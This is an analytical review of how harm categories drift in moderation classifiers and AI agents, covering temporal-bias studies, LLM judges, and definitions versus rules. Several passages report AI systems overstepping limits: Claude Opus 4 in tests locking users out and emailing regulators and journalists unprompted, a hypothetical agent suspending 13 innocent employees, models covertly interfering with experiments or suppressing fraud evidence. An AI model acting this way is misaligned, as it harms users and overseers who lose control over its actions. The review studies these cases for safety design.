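A company could escape the loop by not retraining its classifier, but language would keep changing. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) measured how this change affects models, using five collections of social media posts. They first trained and tested models on randomly chosen posts from the same period. They then trained on the earliest 70% of posts and tested on the latest 15%, keeping the proportion of abusive posts the same in both tests. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for the random test, then the result for the later posts. The last column is recall divided by precision, expressed as the number of posts flagged for every 100 abusive ones.

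| Posts | Time span | Recall | Precision | Flags per 100 abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 84% → 40% | 83% → 88% | 102 → 46 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 84% → 77% | 89% → 86% | 95 → 90 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 50% → 31% | 65% → 52% | 78 → 60 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 55% → 42% | 66% → 84% | 84 → 51 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 64% → 75% | 75% → 66% | 86 → 113 |

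In four of the five collections, the models flagged fewer of the later posts and missed more abuse. In the first collection, many of the later abusive tweets were about contestants on an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*. The human labellers knew who the contestants were and counted hostile tweets about the women as sexist. The names were rare in the model's training data, so it missed the tweets unless they also contained a word such as "girls". Part of the drop in that collection is therefore an accident of how its researchers searched for tweets, since the show was one of their search terms.

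The Chinese model, by contrast, flagged about a third more posts, and wrong flags rose from roughly 22 to 38 for every 100 abusive posts. The wrongly flagged posts included a comment that domestic violence can affect anyone, which uses many of the same words as abusive posts. Yet the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed (from 77.5 to 76.8, averaged over abusive and harmless posts). A team that watched only this score would have concluded that the classifier still worked about as well as before.

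*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) used data closer to a real moderation queue, 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had read every comment before publication and rejected about 6.6%. A model trained on the first year of comments had an F1 score of 0.655 in November 2019 and 0.473 in June 2020, with both precision and recall falling. COVID-19 had arrived between those dates, and the word "corona", absent from the training data, appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020.

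The age of the training data explains only part of the decline. Justen and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of comments from the whole period, including the pandemic, and its score also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572. The gap between the two models grew from about 4 points to 10, which is a better estimate of the effect of ageing, though it may be too low because two-thirds of the second model's data were also old. The rest of the decline could be because the later comments were harder to judge or because the moderators had changed their standard. Justen and colleagues think a change in the comments is more likely than a change in what moderators consider abusive, but they can't separate the two with their data.

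They also describe an earlier study by Florio and colleagues in which two models trained on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 lost 23 and 28 points of F1 within six months of testing in 2018 and 2019. *HALTT* (2026), a November paper on how hateful vocabulary changes over a century, cites such sharp drops as a consistent finding. Most of these models were small and learned from a few thousand examples. Jin and colleagues also simply asked a larger language model whether each post was abusive, and it did no worse on the later posts. But the model was newer than all the English posts they gave it, so the test doesn't show how it would handle slang that appeared after its training.

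### Repairs that widen the category

An ageing classifier usually errs by missing things, so its owner will want to restore recall. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a system that watches for signs of ageing and then retrains the classifier on a small set of recent examples. One test applied a classifier trained on earlier news-site comments to comments from 2017. A general measure of change in the text stayed far below its alarm level, and the share of comments flagged hardly moved. But attacks on people's identity had become about 3 percentage points more common, and the share of all comments that were toxic and that the classifier missed had risen by 1.2 points, which counting flags would not have revealed.

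Xin and colleagues then retrained the classifier on 800 examples. They reserved 60% of the places for toxic comments that it was likely to miss and 25% for harmless ones that it was likely to flag. They also reset its threshold, aiming for a recall of 85%. On the news comments, recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, and wrong flags fell slightly, from 10.8% to 10.6% of all comments. (Xin and colleagues don't report wrong flags directly, but what remains after subtracting correct decisions and misses must be wrong flags.)

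The second, harder test used DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool classifiers like this one, which had learned from ordinary toxic comments. Retraining raised recall from 71% to 85% and cut missed posts from 15.9% to 8.1% of all posts, but wrong flags rose from 28% to 32% of all posts. Since only about 45% of the posts were harmless, the updated classifier wrongly flagged around 71% of the harmless ones, up from 63%. Real posts are much easier to classify, so the rates themselves mean little, but the increase is important. Retraining improved the classifier by its designers' main measure while widening the category in practice, though the news comments show that it doesn't always widen the category.

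These tests used existing human labels to find the misses. A live system would often lack such labels, so Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews, warning words and disagreement between models. The last two would restore the loop, because automated judgements would again determine what counts as a miss.

Enforcement may also change what people post, so even a classifier with fixed settings receives different material. In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin (2026) simulated 240 users who learn from punishment and reward while a regulator acts on the labels of an imperfect classifier. In one experiment, cautious users drifted towards harmless posts and risk-taking users towards dangerous ones. The share of "productive" posts, which help users to work together, fell from 45% to 32%, while harmless posts rose from 35% to 46% and dangerous ones from 20% to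 22%. Itkin's measure of harm from misses, wrong flags and enforcement itself did not change significantly.

If a company retrained its classifier on the new mixture, the classifier would train on fewer productive posts and might become worse at recognising them. Itkin's simulation doesn't test this because its classifier never retrains. The simulation is also weak evidence that wrong flags discourage useful posts, because the mixture shifted in the same way when the classifier was perfect, and Itkin assumed the rules linking behaviour to content.

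A search found no field study that followed a real moderation classifier through repeated retraining on its own decisions. Taori and Hashimoto tested such retraining on pictures and generated text, Justen and colleagues used only human decisions, and Xin and colleagues updated their classifier once, on stored data.

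## How AI agents interpret an instruction to counter something

In the cases described so far, the boundary moved when someone changed a threshold, labelled new examples or retrained a model. An AI agent can move it during a single task, within a few hours.

The AI agents discussed here are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as email, file search or a company's account system. A classifier gives each item a score, and its owner has already decided what to do at each score. An agent told to "protect the company from threats" has to work out what a threat is, look for examples and choose what to do about each one. It may also write notes for itself or instructions for other agents, and whichever agent reads them later may accept them without question.

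### An invented security agent

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company with 2,000 employees gives an agent access to its login records and tells it to "find and counter threats to our data".

| Step | What the agent does | What "threat" now covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists what to look for: break-ins, malicious software and staff who leak files | Intruders and dishonest employees |
| 2 | Sees that an analyst downloaded 4,000 files at 2 a.m. and notes "possible data theft, unconfirmed" | The same, plus one open question |
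| 3 | Shortens its notes: "Data theft by bulk download at night (1 case)" | Bulk downloads at night |
| 4 | Searches for the same pattern and finds 12 more people | 13 employees |
| 5 | Tells a second agent, which manages accounts, to "suspend the 13 accounts involved in data theft" | Anyone on the list |

The analyst had scheduled a quarterly report to run overnight, and the other 12 run similar jobs. Anyone in their department could have explained this. Nobody changed the instruction, and the agent's reading of it in step 1 was reasonable.

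Step 3 probably did the most damage, because it dropped the word "unconfirmed". From then on, the agent looked for more cases of something it had never established. The second agent received the conclusion without the evidence, so it could only accept the list or repeat the whole investigation.

Another model might not notice the missing word. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models judge whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. The researchers made some edits to the claims that should have changed the verdict and some that should not. When they set the judges' cut-offs so that verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, the judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The judges were also worse at noticing that a claim had become more certain, for example because a hedge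 was removed, than at noticing that it covered more situations. The claims came from research, not security notes, but an agent that shortens its notes can easily make the same kind of edit.

### Where the meaning of the word comes from

Studies of model judges (language models that give a verdict on one item at a time) suggest that writing a definition of the category into the instruction helps less than an owner would expect.

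*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges on whether requests to a chatbot were safe. Removing the safety definition from the prompt hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges had already learned a similar definition in training. The researchers then tried different definitions. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral questions unsafe, such as where to find resources on self-harm. On a collection of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

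The judges adapted more than twice as much when the researchers left out the idea of safety and asked them to sort the same prompts into "class 1" and "class 2", using the same descriptions. The word "safe" seems to carry a meaning that competes with the written description. "Threat" and "misinformation" may well do the same, although Alloula and colleagues didn't test them.

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models, most from 2024, label toxic comments from social media, games and news sites. They first gave each model only the category's name, and adding definitions or examples then corrected just 34.8% of the models' mistakes. Definitions did change how much the models flagged, though. Narrow definitions borrowed from other datasets made them flag too little, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them flag too much, by 9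 to 13 points. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so an owner who supplied the wrong definition would get no warning from it.

A written definition can also remove things by accident. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four current models hateful statements that were identical except for the group they targeted. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements, but two missed statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. One of the two tended to explain these misses by calling the statement a personal dislike. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap, and it led one model to stop covering immigrants, whom the definition had left out. The mistakes that all four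 models shared were mostly about abuse aimed at individuals, where the models defined hate speech more broadly than the benchmark did. The same model can therefore apply a category too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others.

A mismatch of this kind becomes drift only if it changes. This happens when the owner replaces the model with a newer one that interprets the word differently, even though the instruction hasn't changed.

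### When the instruction names no particular kind of harm

Unlike "find phishing emails", the instruction "counter threats" doesn't specify what to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how this affects judges. They produced chatbot answers with a hidden agenda, such as promoting a product or playing on the user's fears, and an equal number of clean answers. In the first test, judges received a description of the specific manipulation to look for. In the second, they had to say whether an answer contained any hidden intention.

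| Judge | Clean answers wrongly flagged, specific question | The same, general question | Manipulative answers missed, specific question | The same, general question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 66% | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 19% | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| o3 | 10% | 3% | 22% | 52% |

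With the general question, Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, flagged two-thirds of the clean answers, while OpenAI's o3, from the same year, missed half of the manipulative ones. A vague instruction can thus widen or narrow a category, depending on the model. Each answer's label covered only one kind of manipulation, so a judge that correctly spotted another kind would have been marked wrong. This somewhat overstates the rise in false flags for Claude Opus 4.

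Listing every kind of harm isn't a reliable fix either. When Srivastav and colleagues described all ten kinds of manipulation in one prompt, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 29% of clean answers and GPT-5.4 flagged 21%, both higher than with the general question. One plausible reason is that a longer list gives a clean answer more chances to resemble something on it.

### How a model can be both rigid and changeable

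Agents read a lot while they work, and what they read can change their views. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) compares several models' answers to the same questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions. It also changed 40.6% of its actions in tasks where choosing a tool implied taking a side.

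The models shifted less when nobody was arguing with them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts by political and historical figures. Models that did their own research on such topics changed 2% to 11% of their stated positions, but 8% to 25% of their actions. When the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, the shifts didn't consistently shrink, so the general slant of the material may matter more than specific facts.

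The questions were about morality, safety and politics, and for the safety debates the researchers picked requests on which the two models disagreed from the start. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would change its judgment about a suspicious login. Still, a security agent that reads attack reports all day accumulates a lot of text with a common slant.

How firmly a model holds a judgment depends on the case, which partly explains the apparent contradiction with the finding that judges hardly respond to new definitions. Casanova and colleagues found that extra instructions corrected 51.8% of mistakes made with moderate confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with the highest confidence. In Alloula's experiments, background information changed more verdicts when a prompt contained unfamiliar words. A model will probably keep treating a phishing email as a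 threat whatever else it reads, but other information could change whether it treats a large download at night as one. An agent's category should therefore drift mostly in borderline cases, as happened with Levari's dots.

A definition also has only a few sentences to override what the model learned in training, whereas an agent's accumulated context can run to tens of thousands of words. An owner may therefore find that a week of alarming reading shifts the boundary when a deliberate redefinition did not. It's unclear how often this happens, because none of these studies tested the same model on the same borderline cases with both a new definition and a long working history.

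An agent's interpretation of an instruction can also change when it talks to the people it acts against. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of nine model judges under pressure, points out that a judge can explain and defend its verdict in conversation, and that an affected person, or an AI acting for them, could argue back in an automated appeal. Most model judges today answer once, without hearing objections. A judge that hears them could correct its mistakes, but it could also give way to whoever argues best.

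### When agents acted on suspected wrongdoing

An agent also has to choose what to do about the cases it finds. The best-known evidence about this choice involves a category that nobody had told the model to act against.

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took "very bold action" on its own initiative, locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. This happened in tests where users were doing something egregiously wrong, the model had access to a command line, and its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly".

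In one test the model managed information for a fictional drug company. It had instructions to act boldly in service of values including integrity and public welfare, and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. While answering a simulated user's loosely related question, the model came across a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the user could step in, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector, with copies to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica.

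Those instructions did not mention fraud or regulators. The model supplied the category (serious wrongdoing), classified the documents under it, and selected the response. The testers had written overwhelming evidence into this scenario, but Anthropic worried about agents with "incomplete or misleading information" and advised users to be careful with instructions that invite this kind of initiative. It saw similar but milder behaviour with subtler prompts.

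Earlier Claude models also took bold action, though less often than Claude Opus 4. Across 414 test conversations, Anthropic counted 58 in which Claude Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are useful only for comparing models, because the testers designed many of the conversations to provoke odd behaviour. Anthropic linked the pattern to a broader increase in initiative, which included tidying up a whole piece of code when a user had asked for one change.

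*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tested later models on a range of staged misconduct and found that some model families reported it to outsiders without being asked much more often than others. In a 2026 case study of AI research work, Anthropic found that some models interfered without permission in experiments they objected to, several of them openly and at least one covertly.

Other models erred in the opposite direction. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) placed 16 recent models in a scenario where a company stood to profit if evidence of fraud and harm disappeared. Most chose to suppress the evidence, though some resisted firmly. The Claude Opus 4 tests therefore don't show that agents are generally too eager to intervene.

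### Whether machines should report wrongdoing

In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) think that machines should be able to blow the whistle, but only under rules. Their main reason is that companies know far more about their products than users do, and an agent inside a system could correct some of that imbalance. Websites, for example, often collect data after a visitor has refused consent. A program that noticed this could alert the company and then, if nothing changed, an auditor and eventually the regulator. AI systems also process more data than people can check. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay that favours the idea, adds that agents inside AI companies can already read the files and messages where misconduct would show up.

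The arguments against reporting are strongest when the agent reports on its own user. Slavkovik and colleagues describe two examples from earlier research. In one, a smart speaker records people planning a terrorist attack. In the other, a smart house detects marijuana smoke from a teenager's room and calls the police. Both crimes happen at home, and a category such as "illegal activity" covers both. Slavkovik and colleagues would protect privacy in the home very strongly, and they limit the term whistleblowing to reports about the company that made or deployed the agent. A reporting channel could also attract false reports, and attackers might exploit it to extract confidential information. The EU protects people who report wrongdoing, but it isn't clear whether this covers an engineer who builds a machine to report it, or who is liable when the machine is wrong.

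Serious wrongdoing is rare, so an AI that reports it could make more false reports than true ones even with a low error rate. *AIs as Whistleblowers* concedes that developers haven't yet trained models to match their reports to the strength of the evidence, but expects that developers could.

### Prohibitions and goals

The harm done by widening a category depends on the kind of instruction it appears in. A prohibition such as "Do not help anyone steal data" limits what the agent itself may do, whereas a goal such as "Reduce data theft" requires the agent to change what happens in the world, including what other people do.

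The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for a theory that aims to minimise violations of rights overall. If a mob is killing people and burning houses because of a crime, such a theory could require someone to frame a man they know is innocent, because punishing him would calm the mob and reduce the total number of violations. Nozick rejected this view of rights. He saw them as "side constraints", which rule out certain actions whatever goal a person is pursuing, so nobody may frame the innocent man, even to prevent more violations by others.

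The invented security agent could reason in the way Nozick rejected. If its goal is to minimise breaches of confidentiality, it might search employees' private messages for signs of a leak, committing many small breaches to prevent a large one. If it were instead prohibited from breaching confidentiality, it could not carry out that search.

The same mistake also does more harm under a goal than under a prohibition. Suppose the agent has come to regard bulk downloads at night as data theft, and so wrongly treats 13 people as thieves. Under a prohibition, the mistake matters only when one of them asks the agent for help. If 3 do so in a month, and each spends 10 minutes finding another way to schedule the report, they lose half an hour in total. Under a goal, the agent looks for all 13 and suspends their accounts. If each loses four hours of work, the total is 52 hours, or about 100 times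 as much.

Part of that difference comes from how many people the agent's mistakes can affect. Under a prohibition, it can only make mistakes about the requests it receives, but under a goal it can make them about anyone it can find. The rest comes from the action the agent takes, since a suspension leaves people worse off than they were and a refusal does not. People also know when they have been refused and can complain, but someone an agent has quietly reported may never find out. An agent rewarded for each confirmed threat would have even more reason to search for threats.

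Prohibitions can also cause problems, as biologists found when Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions to Fable 5. A refusal can do serious harm when people depend on the agent and have no alternative, as they might if it controlled a hospital's drug cabinet. But the harm from a prohibition is usually smaller and easier to reverse than the harm from an instruction to counter something.

### The harm that abstaining allows

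An agent that only abstains will let some terrible things happen. If the smart speaker in the terrorism example stays silent, many people may die, and it would be little comfort that the device broke no rule. Nozick himself left open whether an agent may violate a side constraint to avoid a moral catastrophe.

Rivasseau and Fung's scenario shows the limits of a prohibition. If the models had obeyed a rule against destroying evidence, someone else could have found the evidence later, but obeying the rule would not have alerted anyone to the crime.

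An agent can respond in ways that fall between silence and calling the police, such as refusing to continue, telling the user why, or raising the matter with someone in the company whose job is to deal with it. These responses prevent less harm than direct intervention when the agent is right, but they do much less damage when it is wrong, because a person checks the facts before anything irreversible happens. They fail when the person who receives the report is the wrongdoer.

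Both leading American developers have chosen roughly this middle course. The absolute rules in the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 limit Claude's own actions. They forbid Claude to help with an attack using weapons of mass destruction, for instance, but don't direct it to prevent such attacks by others. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, but asks Claude to rule this out for now, on the grounds that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful and society hasn't prepared for such reports.

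The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, was stricter as of the end of 2025. It barred models from adopting certain aims of their own, including enforcing law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. If someone was in imminent danger, the model was to help within the conversation and not contact the authorities on its own initiative.

Both documents deal mainly with goals that a model might adopt without being asked. The security agent's goal came from its owner, who told it to find and counter threats and gave it a way to get accounts suspended. Rules against a model deciding on its own to enforce something don't define what counts as a threat when an owner has asked for enforcement.

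## How to specify a category and check that it holds

The invented security agent suspended 13 innocent people after being told to "find and counter threats to our data". Its owner could have given it a list instead: logins with stolen passwords, malicious software, and company files sent to outside addresses. A scheduled overnight download is not on the list, so the agent would have left all 13 alone. But it would also have ignored an employee who photographed secret files on a screen.

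### A closed list or a general standard

Lawyers call the general instruction a standard and the list a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the work each requires. A rule usually takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to apply, because everyone who follows or enforces it has to work out what it means. If a good list takes 200 hours to write and saves a reviewer one minute per decision, it recovers the time spent writing it after 12,000 decisions. Ten reviewers who each handle 300 posts a day would make that many decisions in four days.

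Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of a law on water pollution. The law can list the substances that nobody may release, or it can ban the release of "hazardous" substances and let courts decide afterwards which ones those are. The two versions differ in when someone decides what the law covers. Under the second, which is a standard, whoever applies the law decides this case by case, so what it covers can change while the wording stays the same.

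The wording alone doesn't show whether an instruction is a rule or a standard. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows the courts will rely on a particular government study, a ban on "hazardous" substances works almost like a list. Similarly, "remove hate speech" comes close to being a rule if the model must also follow a fixed set of decided cases. Meta's antifa policy looks like a list of signals, but one of them, "military language", is a standard.

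*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how the amount of detail in the instructions affects AI models applying the policy of Bluesky, a social network. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts by hand. Models given only the names and short descriptions of the banned categories flagged the most posts, far more than the human labellers. Adding detailed rules, including what each category leaves out, roughly halved the flags and raised the F1 score by up to 25%.

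This is consistent with the earlier finding that definitions hardly change a model's verdicts. In Majumdar's experiment, 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same however much of the policy it received. Only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts broke the rules, so a model that initially flagged 8% of the posts could halve its flags by changing 4% of its decisions.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried giving the models past decisions instead of detailed rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 did about equally well either way. Gemma 4, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, applied the category more broadly when given examples. Its recall on a random sample of posts rose from 67% to 92% while its precision fell from 42% to 31%, so its flags rose from about 160 to nearly 300 for every 100 harmful posts. These figures are rough because the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts. Models did even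 worse when the examples were the past removals most similar to the post in question, and flagged too many posts as rude. An agent that looks up its own earlier actions before deciding on a new case could make the same mistake.

A little detail may be enough to specify a category. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, had a language model audit 37,286 moderation decisions from AskReddit, a large Reddit forum. The model audited the same decisions three times, each time with a different amount of the forum's rules, and assessed whether those rules could also have justified the opposite decision.

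| What the auditing model saw | Ambiguous decisions |
|---|---|
| Titles of the rules | 18.2% |
| Titles and short descriptions | 8.8% |
| Full text, with examples and exceptions | 7.4% |

The ambiguous share of removals fell from 32.0% to 10.2% with the short descriptions, and the full text did not reduce it further. These percentages depend on one model's reading of the rules, although its assessments matched those of 121 people fairly well on 30 cases.

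The usual argument against detailed rules is that they create loopholes. O'Herlihy and Català defend Reddit's broad rules this way, arguing that moderators can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Detailed rules also take effort to use. Meta's policy runs to about 26,000 words and Bluesky's to 3,000. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions, they never cited 40% of its 177 rules. Some of those rules may cover rare violations, but an owner who adds a rule should check that it changes at least one decision.

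A closed list and a general standard can also work together. The security agent could act only on the listed threats and report anything else suspicious to a named person. That person would then hear about both the employee who photographs the screen and the analyst with the overnight download, and the analyst could explain the download.

### Exceptions and effects

An exception works only if it appears in the text that labellers and models apply. Meta's allowance for posts that condemn atrocities did not appear there. Every exception also gives offenders something to imitate. If a rule allows graphic videos that "raise awareness", people who enjoy such videos will add a caption about awareness. An exception is therefore better tied to something hard to fake, such as being posted from an established news organisation's account, though this excludes ordinary witnesses.

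The owner must also decide whether to define the category by a thing's features or by its effects. "False statements about what a vaccine contains" describes features of a post, while "posts that reduce vaccination" describes an effect. The second definition includes accurate news that has this effect, and it is much harder to check. A post's features don't change, so a label based on them stays valid unless the facts about the vaccine change. A label based on effects could become wrong within weeks as readers' mood changes, and nobody could tell whether the system or the public had changed.

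The best features to use are those an offender can't afford to drop, such as the link in a spam message.

### Staying close to known examples

Many categories are too complicated to write down, so a system learns them from examples. In alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, Taylor et al. (2016) describe a way to keep such categories narrow, which they call a conservative concept. They imagine showing an AI system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest description that fits the examples may also fit a uselessly tiny screwdriver that is cheap to make. But if the system accepts only exact copies of what it has seen, it can't make a screwdriver at all. A conservative concept should fall between these extremes.

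*Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the idea with numbers. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers.

| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 100 that it includes |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
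| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

An ordinary learner tends to choose the first rule because it is the simplest. A conservative learner accepts a slightly more complicated rule if it covers fewer numbers, but stops before memorising the examples.

Taylor et al. suggest building this by including only unambiguously positive cases. The system would keep every reasonable rule that fits the examples and act only on cases that all of them include. With the first three rules in the table, it would act on the seven primes. If the fourth also counts as reasonable, it would act only on the four original numbers. The result depends on which rules the designer allows, and Taylor et al. admit that nobody yet knows what makes a conservative concept reasonable.

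Conservative concepts were proposed for things an AI system should produce, but the idea also applies to things it should act against. It can rule out unusual cases that a high threshold does not. In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader suggests that a conservative concept is just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. Yudkowsky replies that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways their makers never noticed. A penalty discourages only the kinds of mistake that occur in the training data. An account that sends thousands of messages a day may get a very high score from a model trained on ordinary scammers, and so pass any threshold. A conservative system would leave it alone because no known scammer sends that many.

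A conservative category will also exclude new threats, because they don't look like old ones either. The rule "prime numbers from 3 to 19" excludes 23, whether or not the person had it in mind. A conservative scam filter would miss the first wave of every new kind of scam, and opponents who knew how it worked would deliberately make their scams look unfamiliar. Arbital suggests flagging unfamiliar steps for a person to check, which would help here too, though it would lengthen the review queue.

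Measuring closeness is also difficult. Majumdar and colleagues collected the 1,000 unmoderated Bluesky posts that most resembled moderated ones. Only 34.6% of them broke the rules. The share among all similar posts would be higher, because Bluesky had already dealt with some of the clearest cases, but general resemblance is not enough to justify removal. A system rewarded for acting will also search for the oddest cases that still count as close. Arbital warns that under enough of this pressure, even a conservative concept may let in something dangerous.

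### Limits on the action

No wording will prevent every mistake, so the owner also has to decide how much damage a mistake can do. The rule for setting thresholds also applies to a choice among several responses. Suppose a harmful post does 100 units of harm if the system leaves it alone, and the platform has three possible responses.

| Response | Harm prevented if the post is harmful | Harm done if it is innocent | Best choice when the probability of harm exceeds |
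|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Removal | 80 | 20 | 28% |
| Account ban | 100 | 200 | 90% |

Removing a post instead of labeling it prevents 50 more units of harm but does 19 more units of harm to an innocent user, so it is worthwhile when the probability is above 19/(19 + 50), or about 28%. The other two figures come from the same calculation. With these graduated responses, an innocent post whose score drifts from 0.05 to 0.25 still gets only a label. If removal were the only response, the threshold would be 20% and the platform would delete the post.

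The response should also fit the seriousness of the violation, which is different from certainty, since a system can be quite sure that a post is mildly rude. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a suitable range on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 and penalises its use outside that range by the square of the distance. Bans suit posts from 0.8 upwards, so banning someone for a post at 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.5², or 0.25. The system may still choose the ban if it expects enough benefit elsewhere, so an outright prohibition is safer than a penalty for actions that nobody can undo.

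A cap on the number of actions protects against errors that nobody predicted. If the security agent could suspend only three accounts a day, ten of the 13 people would have kept working while the first three complained. On a platform that normally removes 1,500 posts a day, a cap of 2,000 takes effect only if the boundary widens or harmful posts surge. Removals then stop, and somebody has to find out which has happened. In a real emergency the cap could block removals that are needed, and attackers could use it up with decoys before posting what they care about. The cap must also remain a ceiling, because a team that treats 2,000 as a quota will widen the category whenever real violations become scarce.

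Requiring a person to approve each irreversible action is expensive but manageable if there are few of them. At six minutes each, 200 account closures a day take 20 hours, which is about three full-time reviewers' work. Approval means little if the reviewers accept everything, so the owner should track how often they refuse and occasionally add a test case that they ought to refuse.

O'Herlihy and Català propose automating decisions only in forums where the rules are clear enough to justify at least 90% of the model's decisions and no more than 15% are ambiguous, and leaving the rest to people. Across 270 Reddit forums, the model would have handled 78.6% of decisions, with roughly half the usual share of unjustifiable ones. Reddit was not yet using the system when they wrote.

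Temporary extensions need an end date. If Meta's lowered thresholds of October 2023 had expired after 14 days, keeping them until December would have required someone to renew them and give a reason. Protection could lapse during a crisis because the person responsible for renewal is on holiday, so the system should send a warning a few days before the end date. Flags made during the extension should also stay out of the training data until someone has reviewed them, because a model trained on them may keep applying the extended category after the extension ends.

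### A fixed set of cases

The most direct way for the owner to test for drift is to run a reference set, a fixed collection of cases, through the system before and after every update. Most of the cases should be borderline, because results for clear ones rarely change. Suppose that after an update, 30 of 1,000 cases go from unflagged to flagged and 6 go the other way. If the update had only changed close calls at random, about as many would have moved in each direction. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 updates, so the category has widened.

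This comparison needs only the system's earlier verdicts. Correct labels are necessary to tell whether the change was an improvement, and they can be hard to get for borderline cases. Two of Majumdar's researchers agreed closely when labelling the full set of posts, but only slightly better than chance when judging which of two models had handled a disputed post better. In O'Herlihy and Català's data, the written rules could support about 80% of the model decisions that looked like misses when compared with those of human moderators. Labellers should therefore be able to answer that the rule doesn't settle the case. If that answer becomes more common, the rule needs rewriting.

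The reference set has to stay out of the training data, since a model that has memorised the answers will pass the test however it handles other cases. The set also contains only old cases, so the owner needs samples of current ones too.

### Samples of flagged and unflagged cases

An auditor draws 400 of last month's flags at random and finds that 360 are correct, a precision of 90%. The 95% margin of error is

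1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 87% and 93%. A fall to 85% would be outside that range. If many earlier audits have established the 90%, a new sample of 400 will reveal such a fall about seven times in eight. If the 90% itself comes from a single sample of 400, the chance is only a little better than even, because both figures are uncertain. With 1,000 flags in each sample, it rises above 90%.

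Unflagged cases are much harder to audit. On a platform with a million posts, a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the system misses 100 harmful posts among the 989,000 or so it doesn't flag, or roughly one in 10,000. A random sample of 400 unflagged posts will almost certainly contain none of them, and the same would be true if recall fell to 80%. To find 40 misses, enough to estimate their total number to within about a third, reviewers would have to read about 400,000 unflagged posts.

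Auditing only flagged posts can hide how narrow a category is. In Majumdar's study, a respectable 83.7% of a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled did break its rules, but Bluesky had caught only 12% of the harmful posts in the random sample.

An auditor can divide the unflagged posts into groups and sample most heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged posts scored just below the threshold and contain 90 of the 100 misses. A random sample of 2,000 from this group would contain about 20 misses, while a sample of the same size from all unflagged posts would probably contain none. Since the sample covers two-ninths of the group, the auditor multiplies 20 by 4.5 to estimate that the group contains 90 misses.

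The remaining 980,000 posts still need at least a small sample, because a classifier gives low scores to threats it doesn't recognise. The estimate for this group will be erratic, since one miss in a sample of 2,000 would imply 490 across the group when the true number might be 10. A miss is therefore best treated as a reason to search for similar posts.

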